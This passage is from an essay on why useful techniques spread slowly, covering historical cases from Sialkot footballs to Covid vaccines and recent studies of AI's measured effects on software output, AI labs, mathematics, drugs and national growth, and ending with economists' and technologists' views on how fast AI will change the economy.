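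The economists had paid a consultant 4,125 dollars to find an improvement, but the consultant found none. Then one of them noticed a different cutting pattern in an online video of a Chinese factory and used it to design a new die. This raised the number of pentagons per sheet from about 250 to 272. They later found the same pattern in a 1990 mathematics paper and on Wikipedia. Anyone in Sialkot could have looked it up, but they would have searched for it only if they already saw the arrangement of pentagons as a problem.

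In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) estimate that the die saved the median company 413 dollars a month. This lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent, but profit margins were only about 8 per cent, so the saving was worth about a tenth of profits. A company that bought the die could recover the full cost in 43 days.

In May 2012, researchers gave the die to 35 companies, with a half-hour demonstration. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One of the city's largest companies, which had been given nothing, heard about the die and bought 32. This suggests that the die worked and that most of the companies given it for free were failing to use it.

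The economists asked the companies why they were not using the new die. Of the 18 that answered, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to work with it. More than 90 per cent of companies paid cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed them down. In later tests, cutters took 27 per cent longer to cut a sheet of pentagons with it. If a cutter spends a third of his time on pentagons, that lowers his hourly pay by about 8 per cent. If he took twice as long over pentagons while learning to use the die, his hourly pay would fall by a quarter during that time.

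The company could easily have made up the difference, because cutters' wages were less than 1 per cent of the cost of a ball. Even if cutting pentagons took twice as long, extra pay for the cutters would have used up only about 15 per cent of the saving on material. But most owners didn't change the way they paid, so they kept the whole gain and their cutters bore the cost. (The large company that bought 32 dies paid its workers a monthly salary with a bonus.)

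Some cutters also misled their employers. One told the researchers privately that the die gave him 10 to 12 extra pentagons per sheet, but told the owner it gave only 2 to 4. An AI adviser relying on the owner's account would have used the same false figure and might reasonably have advised against the die. A more intelligent adviser might have suspected the figure and suggested counting the pentagons.

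### What a month's pay changed

In September 2013 the economists tested whether pay was the obstacle. They reminded the 31 companies still making balls about the die. At 15 of these, chosen at random, they also offered one cutter 150 dollars and one printer 120 dollars, about a month's earnings for each, if the workers showed the owner that they could use it.

Thirteen companies in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of those with the offer had adopted the die, and none of those without the offer had. One company without the offer adopted it in the following six months. The sample is very small, but the difference is large enough that it probably wasn't due to chance.

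Besides changing the workers' pay, the researchers explained to the owners why their cutters might resist and provided free leather for practice. Owners who had understood the problem might have solved it without the bonus. Atkin and colleagues think that most owners knew they could pay workers differently but didn't expect enough useful inventions to make it worthwhile. In either case, several companies overcame an obstacle that had lasted more than a year, at a cost below what the median company would have saved in a month. One cutter refused to take part. He said the payment was not worth the tensions that would follow, because the owner would never pay him for the extra panels.

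Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues increased adoption through months of consulting, while Atkin and colleagues needed only a small payment and a clear demonstration. How much help organisations need to act on advice therefore depends on what is stopping them from using it. In Sialkot, advice on how to pay cutters would have been more useful than an even better die.

### Electric motors and old factories

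These trials lasted only a few years, but some changes take decades even in successful companies. Edwin Mansfield found in 1961 that it took more than ten years for half of the major American iron and steel companies to adopt two important technologies that all of them eventually used. The best-known case is the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David compared it with the computer in a 1990 article, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity.

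The first power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't reach half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew faster in the 1920s, and David linked about half of this acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

In steam-powered factories, a steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. Engineers therefore built factories several storeys high, with the machines crowded near the shafts. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

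David gives a good reason for much of the delay. Existing factories still worked, and it didn't pay to demolish them just to improve the layout. Suppose a factory building lasts 40 years and owners change the layout only when they rebuild. One factory in 40 changes each year, so it takes 20 years to reach half of them, even if every owner knows the best layout from the start. Better advice would shorten this delay only if it showed owners how to get most of the gain in an old building.

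Two other causes of the 40-year delay make it a poor guide to how slowly people learn. Electricity was expensive at first and became cheaper as power companies grew, so factory owners were often right to wait. Engineers also had to work out the new layouts by trial and error, though a superhuman adviser in 1890 might have designed them immediately. The historical record doesn't show how much of the delay came from ignorance of the layouts and how much from the buildings and the price of power.

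### The productivity J-curve

A company that reorganises itself around a new technology may look less productive before it looks more productive. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, after the shape of a graph of productivity over time. Suppose a bakery has ten workers who make 1,000 loaves a day. The owner buys new ovens and assigns two workers to redesign the work and train the others. The bakery now makes 800 loaves a day with the same ten workers, so measured productivity drops by 20 per cent. When the redesign is finished, the two return to baking and the bakery makes 1,300 loaves a day.

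During the redesign, the two workers were producing valuable know-how, but the accounts don't count it as output. Later, the accounts count the extra loaves but not the know-how used to make them. Productivity statistics are therefore too low at first and may be too high later. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that adjusting for investments of this kind related to computer hardware and software would put American productivity at the end of 2017 almost 16 per cent above the official level.

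In 2025 Kristina McElheran and co-authors reported a similar pattern for AI in American manufacturing, using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, but those that had adopted it before 2017 grew faster later. Most of the AI systems in the study came before the models people now ask for advice.

Older businesses suffered most. About a third of their loss came from giving up structured management practices, such as monitoring production against targets. These practices resemble the ones the consultants introduced in Mumbai. The loss was real, not an accounting error, and a good adviser could have warned against it.

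The later gains are less certain than the early losses, because only the early-adopting factories that survived could be observed years afterwards. Executives also can't easily tell the early losses of a J-curve from those of a project that doesn't work, so some companies probably stop too soon and others continue for too long.

### Seventeen years from research to practice

Writers on medicine often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. The figure comes from a 2000 estimate by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren. For each of nine procedures, including flu vaccination and mammography, they looked at the year of an important study and the share of eligible patients receiving the procedure some years later. On average, use had grown by 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate it takes 15.6 years to reach half of the patients, and publishing the research takes about another 1.4 years.

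Balas and Boren got the 17-year figure by extrapolating a straight line from nine very different procedures to an arbitrary endpoint of half of patients. If they had chosen a quarter instead, the same method would have given about nine years. Adoption of new methods also rarely follows a straight line.

In 2011 Zoë Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant reviewed estimates of the delay between health research and its use. Several were close to 17 years, but some started from a laboratory discovery and others from a trial. Their end points also differed, so their agreement is mostly a coincidence. Delays in medicine are often long, but nobody has established a typical length.

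Part of the delay is useful, because later studies overturn some early results. Doctors can adopt a result much faster when it is clear and easy to use. On 16 June 2020, British researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients seriously ill with Covid-19. The government approved it for that use in the National Health Service the same day. Hospitals already had the drug in stock, and doctors had prescribed it for decades.

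### Hybrid corn in Iowa

American farmers adopted hybrid corn almost as quickly as they could buy the seed. Breeders produce hybrid seed by crossing selected lines of plants, and in the 1930s it gave farmers 15 to 20 per cent more grain. Zvi Griliches, in a famous 1957 study, described its spread in each area with an S-shaped curve:

share planted with hybrids = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here t is time in years, K is the share at which adoption levels off, a sets the starting date and b sets the speed. Adoption rises from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level in about 4.4/b years. In Iowa b was close to 1, so this took farmers a little over four years, beginning around 1936. If b had been half as large, it would have taken almost nine.

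Griliches found that hybrid corn spread faster where it raised farmers' profits more. But it also became available at different times, because a variety that grew well in Iowa could fail in Alabama. Breeders had to develop new varieties for each region, and seed companies started with the largest markets. Southern farmers began roughly a decade later for that reason, not mainly because they were slower to accept the idea. The four years also exclude the time scientists spent on the method, which dated from before the First World War.

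High profits alone can't explain why Iowa farmers adopted hybrid corn so quickly, because the Indian practices also repaid the consultants' fee within months, and the Sialkot die repaid its cost in weeks. An Iowa farmer could plant hybrids in one corner of a field and see the difference at harvest. He made the decision, did the work and kept the money, so unlike a Sialkot factory owner, he didn't have to persuade a cutter. Atkin and colleagues make the same contrast between factories and small farms. The farmer also didn't have to understand plant breeding, because the seed company had done it for him.

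### A vaccine in less than a year

Covid-19 vaccines involved far more people and more complicated decisions, but they were also developed quickly. The United States authorised Moderna's vaccine for emergency use 342 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published on 11 January 2020.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 |
| From the design to the first volunteer | 63 |
| From the first volunteer to the start of the large trial | 133 |
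| From the start of the large trial to authorisation | 144 |

Designing the vaccine took two days, less than 1 per cent of the total time. By Amdahl's law, an adviser who designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved only those two days, and the same arithmetic applies to any drug that AI helps to design. A better design might still have helped in other ways, for example by needing one dose instead of two given four weeks apart. Design was that fast only because scientists had spent years developing the technology and studying related viruses.

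Before 2020, vaccines usually took many years to develop, and the mumps vaccine, one of the fastest, took about four. Developers of the Covid-19 vaccines saved time mostly by doing steps in parallel that they would normally do in sequence. Manufacturers made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, because governments had agreed to pay for them in advance. Regulators began examining data before the trials had finished. A failed vaccine would have wasted a great deal of money, but each month of delay cost far more.

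The large trial was harder to shorten. Moderna gave about 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and waited for enough of them to fall ill. The main analysis used 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group. The wait was short because the virus was spreading quickly. If infections had been a tenth as common, it would have taken about ten times as long to get as many cases from the same volunteers. Researchers could have saved some of that time by deliberately infecting volunteers, but regulators and ethics committees would have had to agree, and such a small trial would have provided less evidence about safety.

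After the vaccine was authorised, people still had to agree to take it. A year later, about six in ten Americans had completed the initial course, although the vaccine was free and most adults had been able to get it since the spring. A better vaccine would have made little difference to some of the rest.

### Which limits give way

Money and urgency removed administrative delays, because a regulator can review a file just as well six months earlier. They also removed the financial risk of starting a factory early. They did little to shorten the four weeks between doses or the time it took people to fall ill. A limit that looks physical can still depend on a choice, which may have been made for good reasons. For example, the trial waited for natural infections instead of deliberately infecting volunteers.

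Urgency sped up the vaccines, but it can't speed up every plan at once, because it works partly by moving scarce attention from one problem to another. In 2020, hospitals and regulators put other work aside, and researchers suspended many trials of treatments for other diseases. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues found the same shortage of attention on a small scale when practices lapsed because directors were busy with their other businesses.

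People may take up AI advice faster than this history suggests. In all these cases people gave the advice, and their time was expensive. The consultants in Mumbai left after a few months, whereas an AI adviser could stay for years at little cost. It could train each new plant manager, which would address the main reason that practices disappeared. It could also prepare the records, write the maintenance schedule and check the figures every day, leaving the company with less to do itself.

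An AI adviser would still need the directors to give it access and authority, and half of the companies in Mumbai had no interest in free help. The record may also understate the difficulty, because economists tend to study methods that eventually spread and miss good ideas that nobody adopted.

Better methods can also spread without anyone persuading the owners of badly run companies, because well-run companies can grow and replace those companies. This had not happened in the Indian textile industry. According to the abstract of the 2013 study, reproduced by the Innovation Growth Lab, limits on managers' time seemed to keep good companies from expanding enough to drive out bad ones. If AI could do much of a manager's work, a well-run mill could open more plants, and its competitors would have to improve or close.

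## AI in use in firms, laboratories and science

Programmers were among the first people to use AI heavily at work, and they keep unusually good records. Anyone with access to these records can measure how much code programmers write, how much of it their colleagues accept and how often they release a finished version. We can therefore follow a gain from AI through each stage and calculate how much of it remains at release.

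### From lines of code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the programmer; and autonomous agents, which complete an assignment without supervision.

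The table shows the combined effect of all three on the average developer. A commit is a saved set of related changes. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to the shared code, and a colleague can review those changes first. A release is a version packaged for users.

| Stage | Increase | Share of the increase that reaches releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,630% | 2% |
| Files changed | 290% | 10% |
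| Commits | 180% | 17% |
| Pull requests | 150% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 50% | 60% |
| Releases | 30% | |

Pass-through from commits to releases is thus about a sixth, or a little over a fifth excluding the autonomous agents, whose effect on releases the study could not measure. The figure for lines of code is far lower, but AI tends to write long-winded code, so line counts overstate how much work it has done.

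The 180 per cent is an average of individual percentages, so it gives a lot of weight to developers who write little code. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55 per cent, but together they make only 11 per cent more commits. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three effects add up to about 90 per cent. The figure for releases also covers only developers who had a release in the weeks before adopting the tool, so the top and bottom of the table describe partly different people.

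Developers chose when to adopt AI, and may have done so just as they were starting a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two tools that don't use AI. Commits jumped when developers adopted either tool, but the effect of the first soon faded and that of the second settled at 23 per cent. The effect of interactive agents alone settled at 109 per cent, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of it.

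### Why faster coding adds so few releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with weak links. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They fitted it to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. If one stage produces A times as much as before and people put no more effort into the next, the output of that next stage rises by a factor of

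(0.75 · A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The exponents come from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, equivalent to a bottleneck parameter θ of −3. This bottleneck is tighter than the one Benjamin Jones assumes for laboratories or the one Charles Jones and Tonetti assume for the economy.

If AI could write unlimited code instantly, the formula would give 1.59 times as many changed files. Applying it again at each later stage gives 1.32 times as many commits, 1.20 times as many pull requests, 1.14 times as many projects and 1.09 times as many releases. Autocomplete, which roughly tripled the lines of code, had already brought nearly all of that 9 per cent increase in releases. Its measured effect on releases was 10 per cent.

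Yet interactive agents raised releases by a further 20 per cent, about twice what the model allows for a tool that only writes code. They exceeded that limit by also doing some of the work at later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and its parameters suggestive. Some habits would also appear as bottlenecks in it. For example, a team that publishes a version on the first of every month makes 12 releases a year, however many improvements each contains.

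### Review at one company

A colleague's review is the most obvious human step between writing code and using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged into its code within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use.

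By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up 109 per cent from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of the rise affected everyone at the company, whether or not they used AI. After removing that part, He and colleagues estimate that AI increased pull requests by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods give average increases of 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

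The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that the gain did not come from people splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a public target. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Developers gained 44 per cent in newer parts of the code and perhaps 12 per cent in parts dating from before 2022. Those older parts resemble David's factories, where the existing building limited what a new motor could do.

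Spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. If AI caused the whole increase in pull requests, each additional one cost about $45. That is more than ten times the earlier tool spending per pull request, but still small compared with an engineer's wages.

Reviewers could not keep up with the company's developers, who produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

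| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. By a rough calculation, total commented reviews increased by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. So the company increased the amount of careful human review almost entirely by involving more people. It handled the rest of the extra code by letting AI review it or approving it without comment.

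Human review was a bottleneck here, and the company removed much of the bottleneck by asking people to review less. Less review could let through more bad code, but developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to submit a new feature. These checks would miss security flaws and code that becomes hard to maintain. Either much of the earlier review was unnecessary, or the problems will appear later.

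Other evidence suggests that the amount of AI-written code adds more to reviewers' work than the difficulty of reviewing each piece. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code. That adds far less work than a doubling in the number of pull requests per reviewer.

Human review has declined less at some organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use, the same share as before coding agents became common. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the calculation was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for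 most of it. However, only 17 per cent of pull requests at these organisations showed detectable AI use, compared with about 90 per cent at the company He and colleagues studied.

### More apps and no more users

Finished software has value only if someone uses it. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in several online stores. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The number of new apps in Google's store began to recover modestly after a long decline.

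They then added up how much people used each month's new apps in the first three months after release, measured by ratings in Apple's store and downloads in the other two. Total use did not rise in any of the stores. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent.

One explanation is that many of the new apps are poor. AI makes it easier to publish an app, so people publish ideas they would once have abandoned. If so, the final gain is small because the extra code has little value, and removing the human bottlenecks in production would only produce more bad apps.

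Developers may also be making good apps but struggling to find users for them. People have limited time to spend on their phones, and a search page has only one top result. A better app can then win users only from other apps, so total use stays flat even though those users are better off. Demirer and colleagues argue against this explanation because a growing share of new apps finds almost no audience. But the number of new apps also doubled. If 21 per cent of 50,000 apps reached ten ratings before and 14 per cent of 100,000 do now, the number with at least a small audience rose from 10,500 to 14,000. Some users may well have found an app that suited them better.

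The figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use. For example, a hospital could save a great deal of money by using AI to write software that produces a better staff rota, but this would not appear in app store data.

### Whether the gain is late or capped

The third explanation is that users take time to find new apps, and developers take time to improve them. Interactive agents had been widely available for little more than a year when the study ended. The effect on releases built up gradually after developers adopted the tools. At the company with the doubling target, AI multiplied pull requests by 1.51 after three months and by 1.99 after nine. Both patterns suggest that at least part of the missing gain is delayed, as the productivity J-curve predicts.

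Observation alone can't show whether the gains grew because people learned or because the AI improved. Demirer et al. favour the second explanation, because early adopters of Claude Code sped up sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He et al. tested the same explanation by pretending that a new model had come out in August 2025. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Everyone at the company they studied was using AI more each month, so any date would have seemed to mark an improvement.

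A cap would make pass-through, the share of the increase in commits that reaches releases, fall from one generation of tools to the next. Estimated pass-through was 28 per cent with autocomplete and 19 per cent with interactive agents, but the data are also compatible with a pass-through that stays the same or rises. The effect of autocomplete on releases could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 per cent, which puts its pass-through between about 6 and 50 per cent. The people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 also differed from those who adopted agents in 2025.

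### What AI laboratories report about themselves

AI laboratories employ experts in using AI and can use their own newest models before anyone else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own systems. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged, and the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

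In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed. That month Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

These figures are compatible if writing code is only part of research. By Amdahl's law, a laboratory where coding takes half the time and becomes eight times as fast would progress 1.78 times as fast overall, making about 21 months of progress in a year. That is a large gain, but it falls short of the doubling that Anthropic looked for, which would require coding to take up more than 57 per cent of the time. The calculation overstates AI's effect, since eight times as much code is rarely eight times as useful.

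OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A researcher who intervened by typing a one-sentence correction lost almost no time, but one who had to study the whole problem first may have saved little.

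The laboratories are measuring themselves and the systems they sell. Their staff may also be sincerely mistaken about how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks for which they could use AI, yet they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging how much time the tools save.

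### Whether AI progress can feed on itself

If better AI speeds up AI research, that research will produce still better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no additional researchers or chips. In their model, three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

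return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, the same ratio λ/β as in the long-run records. The paper assumes that both have been tripling every year, so the ratio is 1. It measures capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Each unit increase in the natural log of a system's efficiency adds about 6.5 points on this scale, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

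The remaining number must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point of capability has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, programmers gained little or nothing measurable from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent a point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

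Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated, and they point out that research needs chips as well as people. In one estimate they cite, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If a third is also the right weight for researchers' work, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent a point.

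The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper also cites an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore have grown much more than threefold, which would raise the threshold. The calculation shows what the laboratories would need to measure, but it can't settle whether progress is already self-reinforcing.

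Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of AI on research to grow with each generation of models. They cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. If outsiders confirmed this result, it would weaken Charles Jones's argument that people will long be needed to decide which hypotheses to test.

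But an acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that process falls to zero, the total cost only halves, so progress would be very fast for a while and then slow again. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

AI might also become much better at problems with quick, automatic tests, such as making a program run faster, but improve little at work that takes months to judge. AI research could then accelerate while the rest of the economy gained little. In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call its estimates very loose and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

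### Mathematics and drugs

Benjamin Jones's model predicts that AI will help some fields more than others, because machines can take over more of their work. Mathematics should be one of the fields it helps most, because the work is nearly all thinking and requires no laboratory, patients or raw materials.

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. This was an unusually large amount of new mathematics by one author for people to judge at once. Many manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

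Lean removes most of the work of checking a proof, although a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Without a Lean proof, specialists have to read the argument. If each manuscript takes two weeks, a hundred would take one specialist about four years. AI could help by translating more arguments into Lean. Mathematicians would then mainly have to decide which results are interesting and understand them well enough to build on them.

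The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of progress, because a correct proof has little value if nobody wanted to know the result. But if even a few of the results solve problems that mathematicians had long worked on, then most of the delay between having a better thinker and getting a final result has disappeared in mathematics.

Drug development is near the other end. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, designed rentosertib to treat a fatal disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose the protein to target and the molecule to target it with, and the company had a candidate ready for further testing within about 18 months, in early 2021. Full results from the first trial to look for signs of benefit in patients appeared in June 2025.

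That trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in those on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the result is encouraging but uncertain, and only a larger and longer trial could show that the drug works. Even if AI had designed the molecule in a day, patients would have waited only about a year and a half less.

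Takeda announced in December 2025 that its psoriasis drug, zasocitinib, had succeeded in two large trials. Chemists designed the drug with both physical simulations and machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition.

AI could still transform drug development without shortening trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials. This gain would depend directly on better thinking, but many more trials must be completed to show whether AI-designed drugs fail less often.

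### Workers, firms and national output

The measured effects are much smaller for most workers than for programmers. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers with official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that seemed especially likely to benefit from chatbots, such as teaching, accounting and journalism. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, or roughly an hour of Denmark's 37-hour week.

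A study in Denmark found that using AI chatbots had no detectable effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours, and its data were good enough to rule out average changes of more than about 2 per cent. Denmark's records are excellent, but they cover pay and hours, not what people produced. They would not show whether an accountant who finished her work an hour early checked it again, answered more emails or took a longer lunch. The study also covers only early chatbots, before agents could complete long tasks.

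Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. Together, these forecasts imply a slight fall in employment. The expected productivity gain is less than half a per cent a year, which a firm would struggle to distinguish from the effects of other changes in the business.

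A large gain in one industry can also be hard to see in the national figures. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. If AI had made the industry 30 per cent more productive, in line with the rise in releases, national output would be only about 0.6 per cent higher, and that increase would be spread over several years of normal growth.

Even for programming, the national effect is smaller than the effect on individual users. By one estimate, AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, and this has raised quarterly output, measured in online code contributions, by 3.6 per cent. Experienced programmers gained, while those early in their careers showed no significant benefit. Similarly, the Kenyan entrepreneurs who already knew their business well got more from the same adviser than the others did.

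National output also misses some of the value AI provides. If a man uses a free chatbot to write a letter to his landlord instead of paying a solicitor, he is better off, but the solicitor's lost fee makes measured output fall. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The total value to users was much higher than the chatbot companies' revenue.

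## Expert judgement on whether AI can work around human limits

The economist Tyler Cowen guesses that AI will raise economic growth by half a percentage point a year. Dario Amodei expects it to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. Both expect AI to become extremely capable. They disagree mainly about how much people and institutions will hold it back over the coming decades, and measurements of AI in use today can't settle that.

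### Cowen's case for slow growth

Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, begins with the organisations that are slow to change. When one part of an economy becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and the other parts take up a growing share of spending, which economists call cost disease. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen put government at about 18 per cent of the American economy, healthcare at almost 20 and education at 6 or 7, and said that these and non-profit organisations together made up half of it. These categories overlap, since state schools belong to both government and education, but the total is large even allowing for that. He expects others to take around 30 years to replace the organisations that fail to use AI.

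His other main argument is that the remaining inputs become scarcer as AI improves. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines would depend on how quickly regulators could approve them. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* quotes his list of possible obstacles, including energy, regulation, missing data and "human stupidity". He told Patel that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks clean water even though the intelligence needed to provide it isn't scarce. He also expects people to become the weakest members of any team that includes AI, so these teams would waste most of a better model's extra intelligence.

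Cowen calls his estimate of half a percentage point of extra annual growth "very much a guess", and he didn't derive it from a model. He relies partly on the fact that American growth has rarely been far from 2 per cent. He admits he can't explain this pattern, and since nobody understands it, it could easily end. Growth of 2.5 per cent instead of 2 would make people about 16 per cent richer after 30 years than they would otherwise have been, and 22 per cent richer after 40.

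Patel objected that China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for decades. Cowen answered that China had started from an income of around 200 dollars per person. He also doubted that doubling the world's population would noticeably speed up economic growth, though he agreed that a world with a tenth as many people could not have built today's economy.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the interview by accusing Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy. The name comes from the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has only a fixed amount of work to do. Mowshowitz thinks Cowen's own expectations imply more growth than Cowen predicts.

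Cowen's growth figure can be checked against his remark to Patel that a drug that would have taken 20 years might take 10. If all technology arrived ten years sooner but new inventions came no more often, the economy would end up ten years ahead. At the recent rate of productivity growth in American business, that would make it about 13 per cent more productive, which would add 0.4 percentage points a year to growth if the gain took 30 years. If AI also doubled the number of inventions each year, growth would rise by more than one percentage point. Cowen's figure is therefore reasonable if AI only makes technology arrive sooner, but too low if AI also doubles the rate of invention.

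### Adoption at human speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to change society slowly. Their guide to their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology describes four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and then organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster progress in the laboratory doesn't speed up the later stages. They expect this to hold even if AI learns to improve itself, though they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong in that case.

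They warn against confusing access to AI with use of it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. About 12 per cent of American doctors said in 2024 that they asked chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent in 2023. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that each hour spent with AI saved about 15 minutes.

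All these figures predate the agents that now complete long tasks. The figure about reasoning models also shows how quickly a barrier can disappear. GPT-5, released in August 2025, selected automatically when to reason, and the use of reasoning rose dramatically without users learning anything new. Barriers last longer when removing them requires many people to agree. Air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it.

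Narayanan and Kapoor also note that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier technology had already made quick, while regulation holds back the slow ones. They add that in competitive fields such as law, much of the gain may go into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can file twice as many documents, neither is better off.

The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first without following the path of earlier technologies. This is a fair logical point, because slow early adoption is compatible with a permanent limit, a productivity J-curve or an eventual explosion in growth.

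### Amodei's five limits

Amodei accepts most of these obstacles. He lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, machines and people
- a lack of data
- the unpredictability of some systems
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

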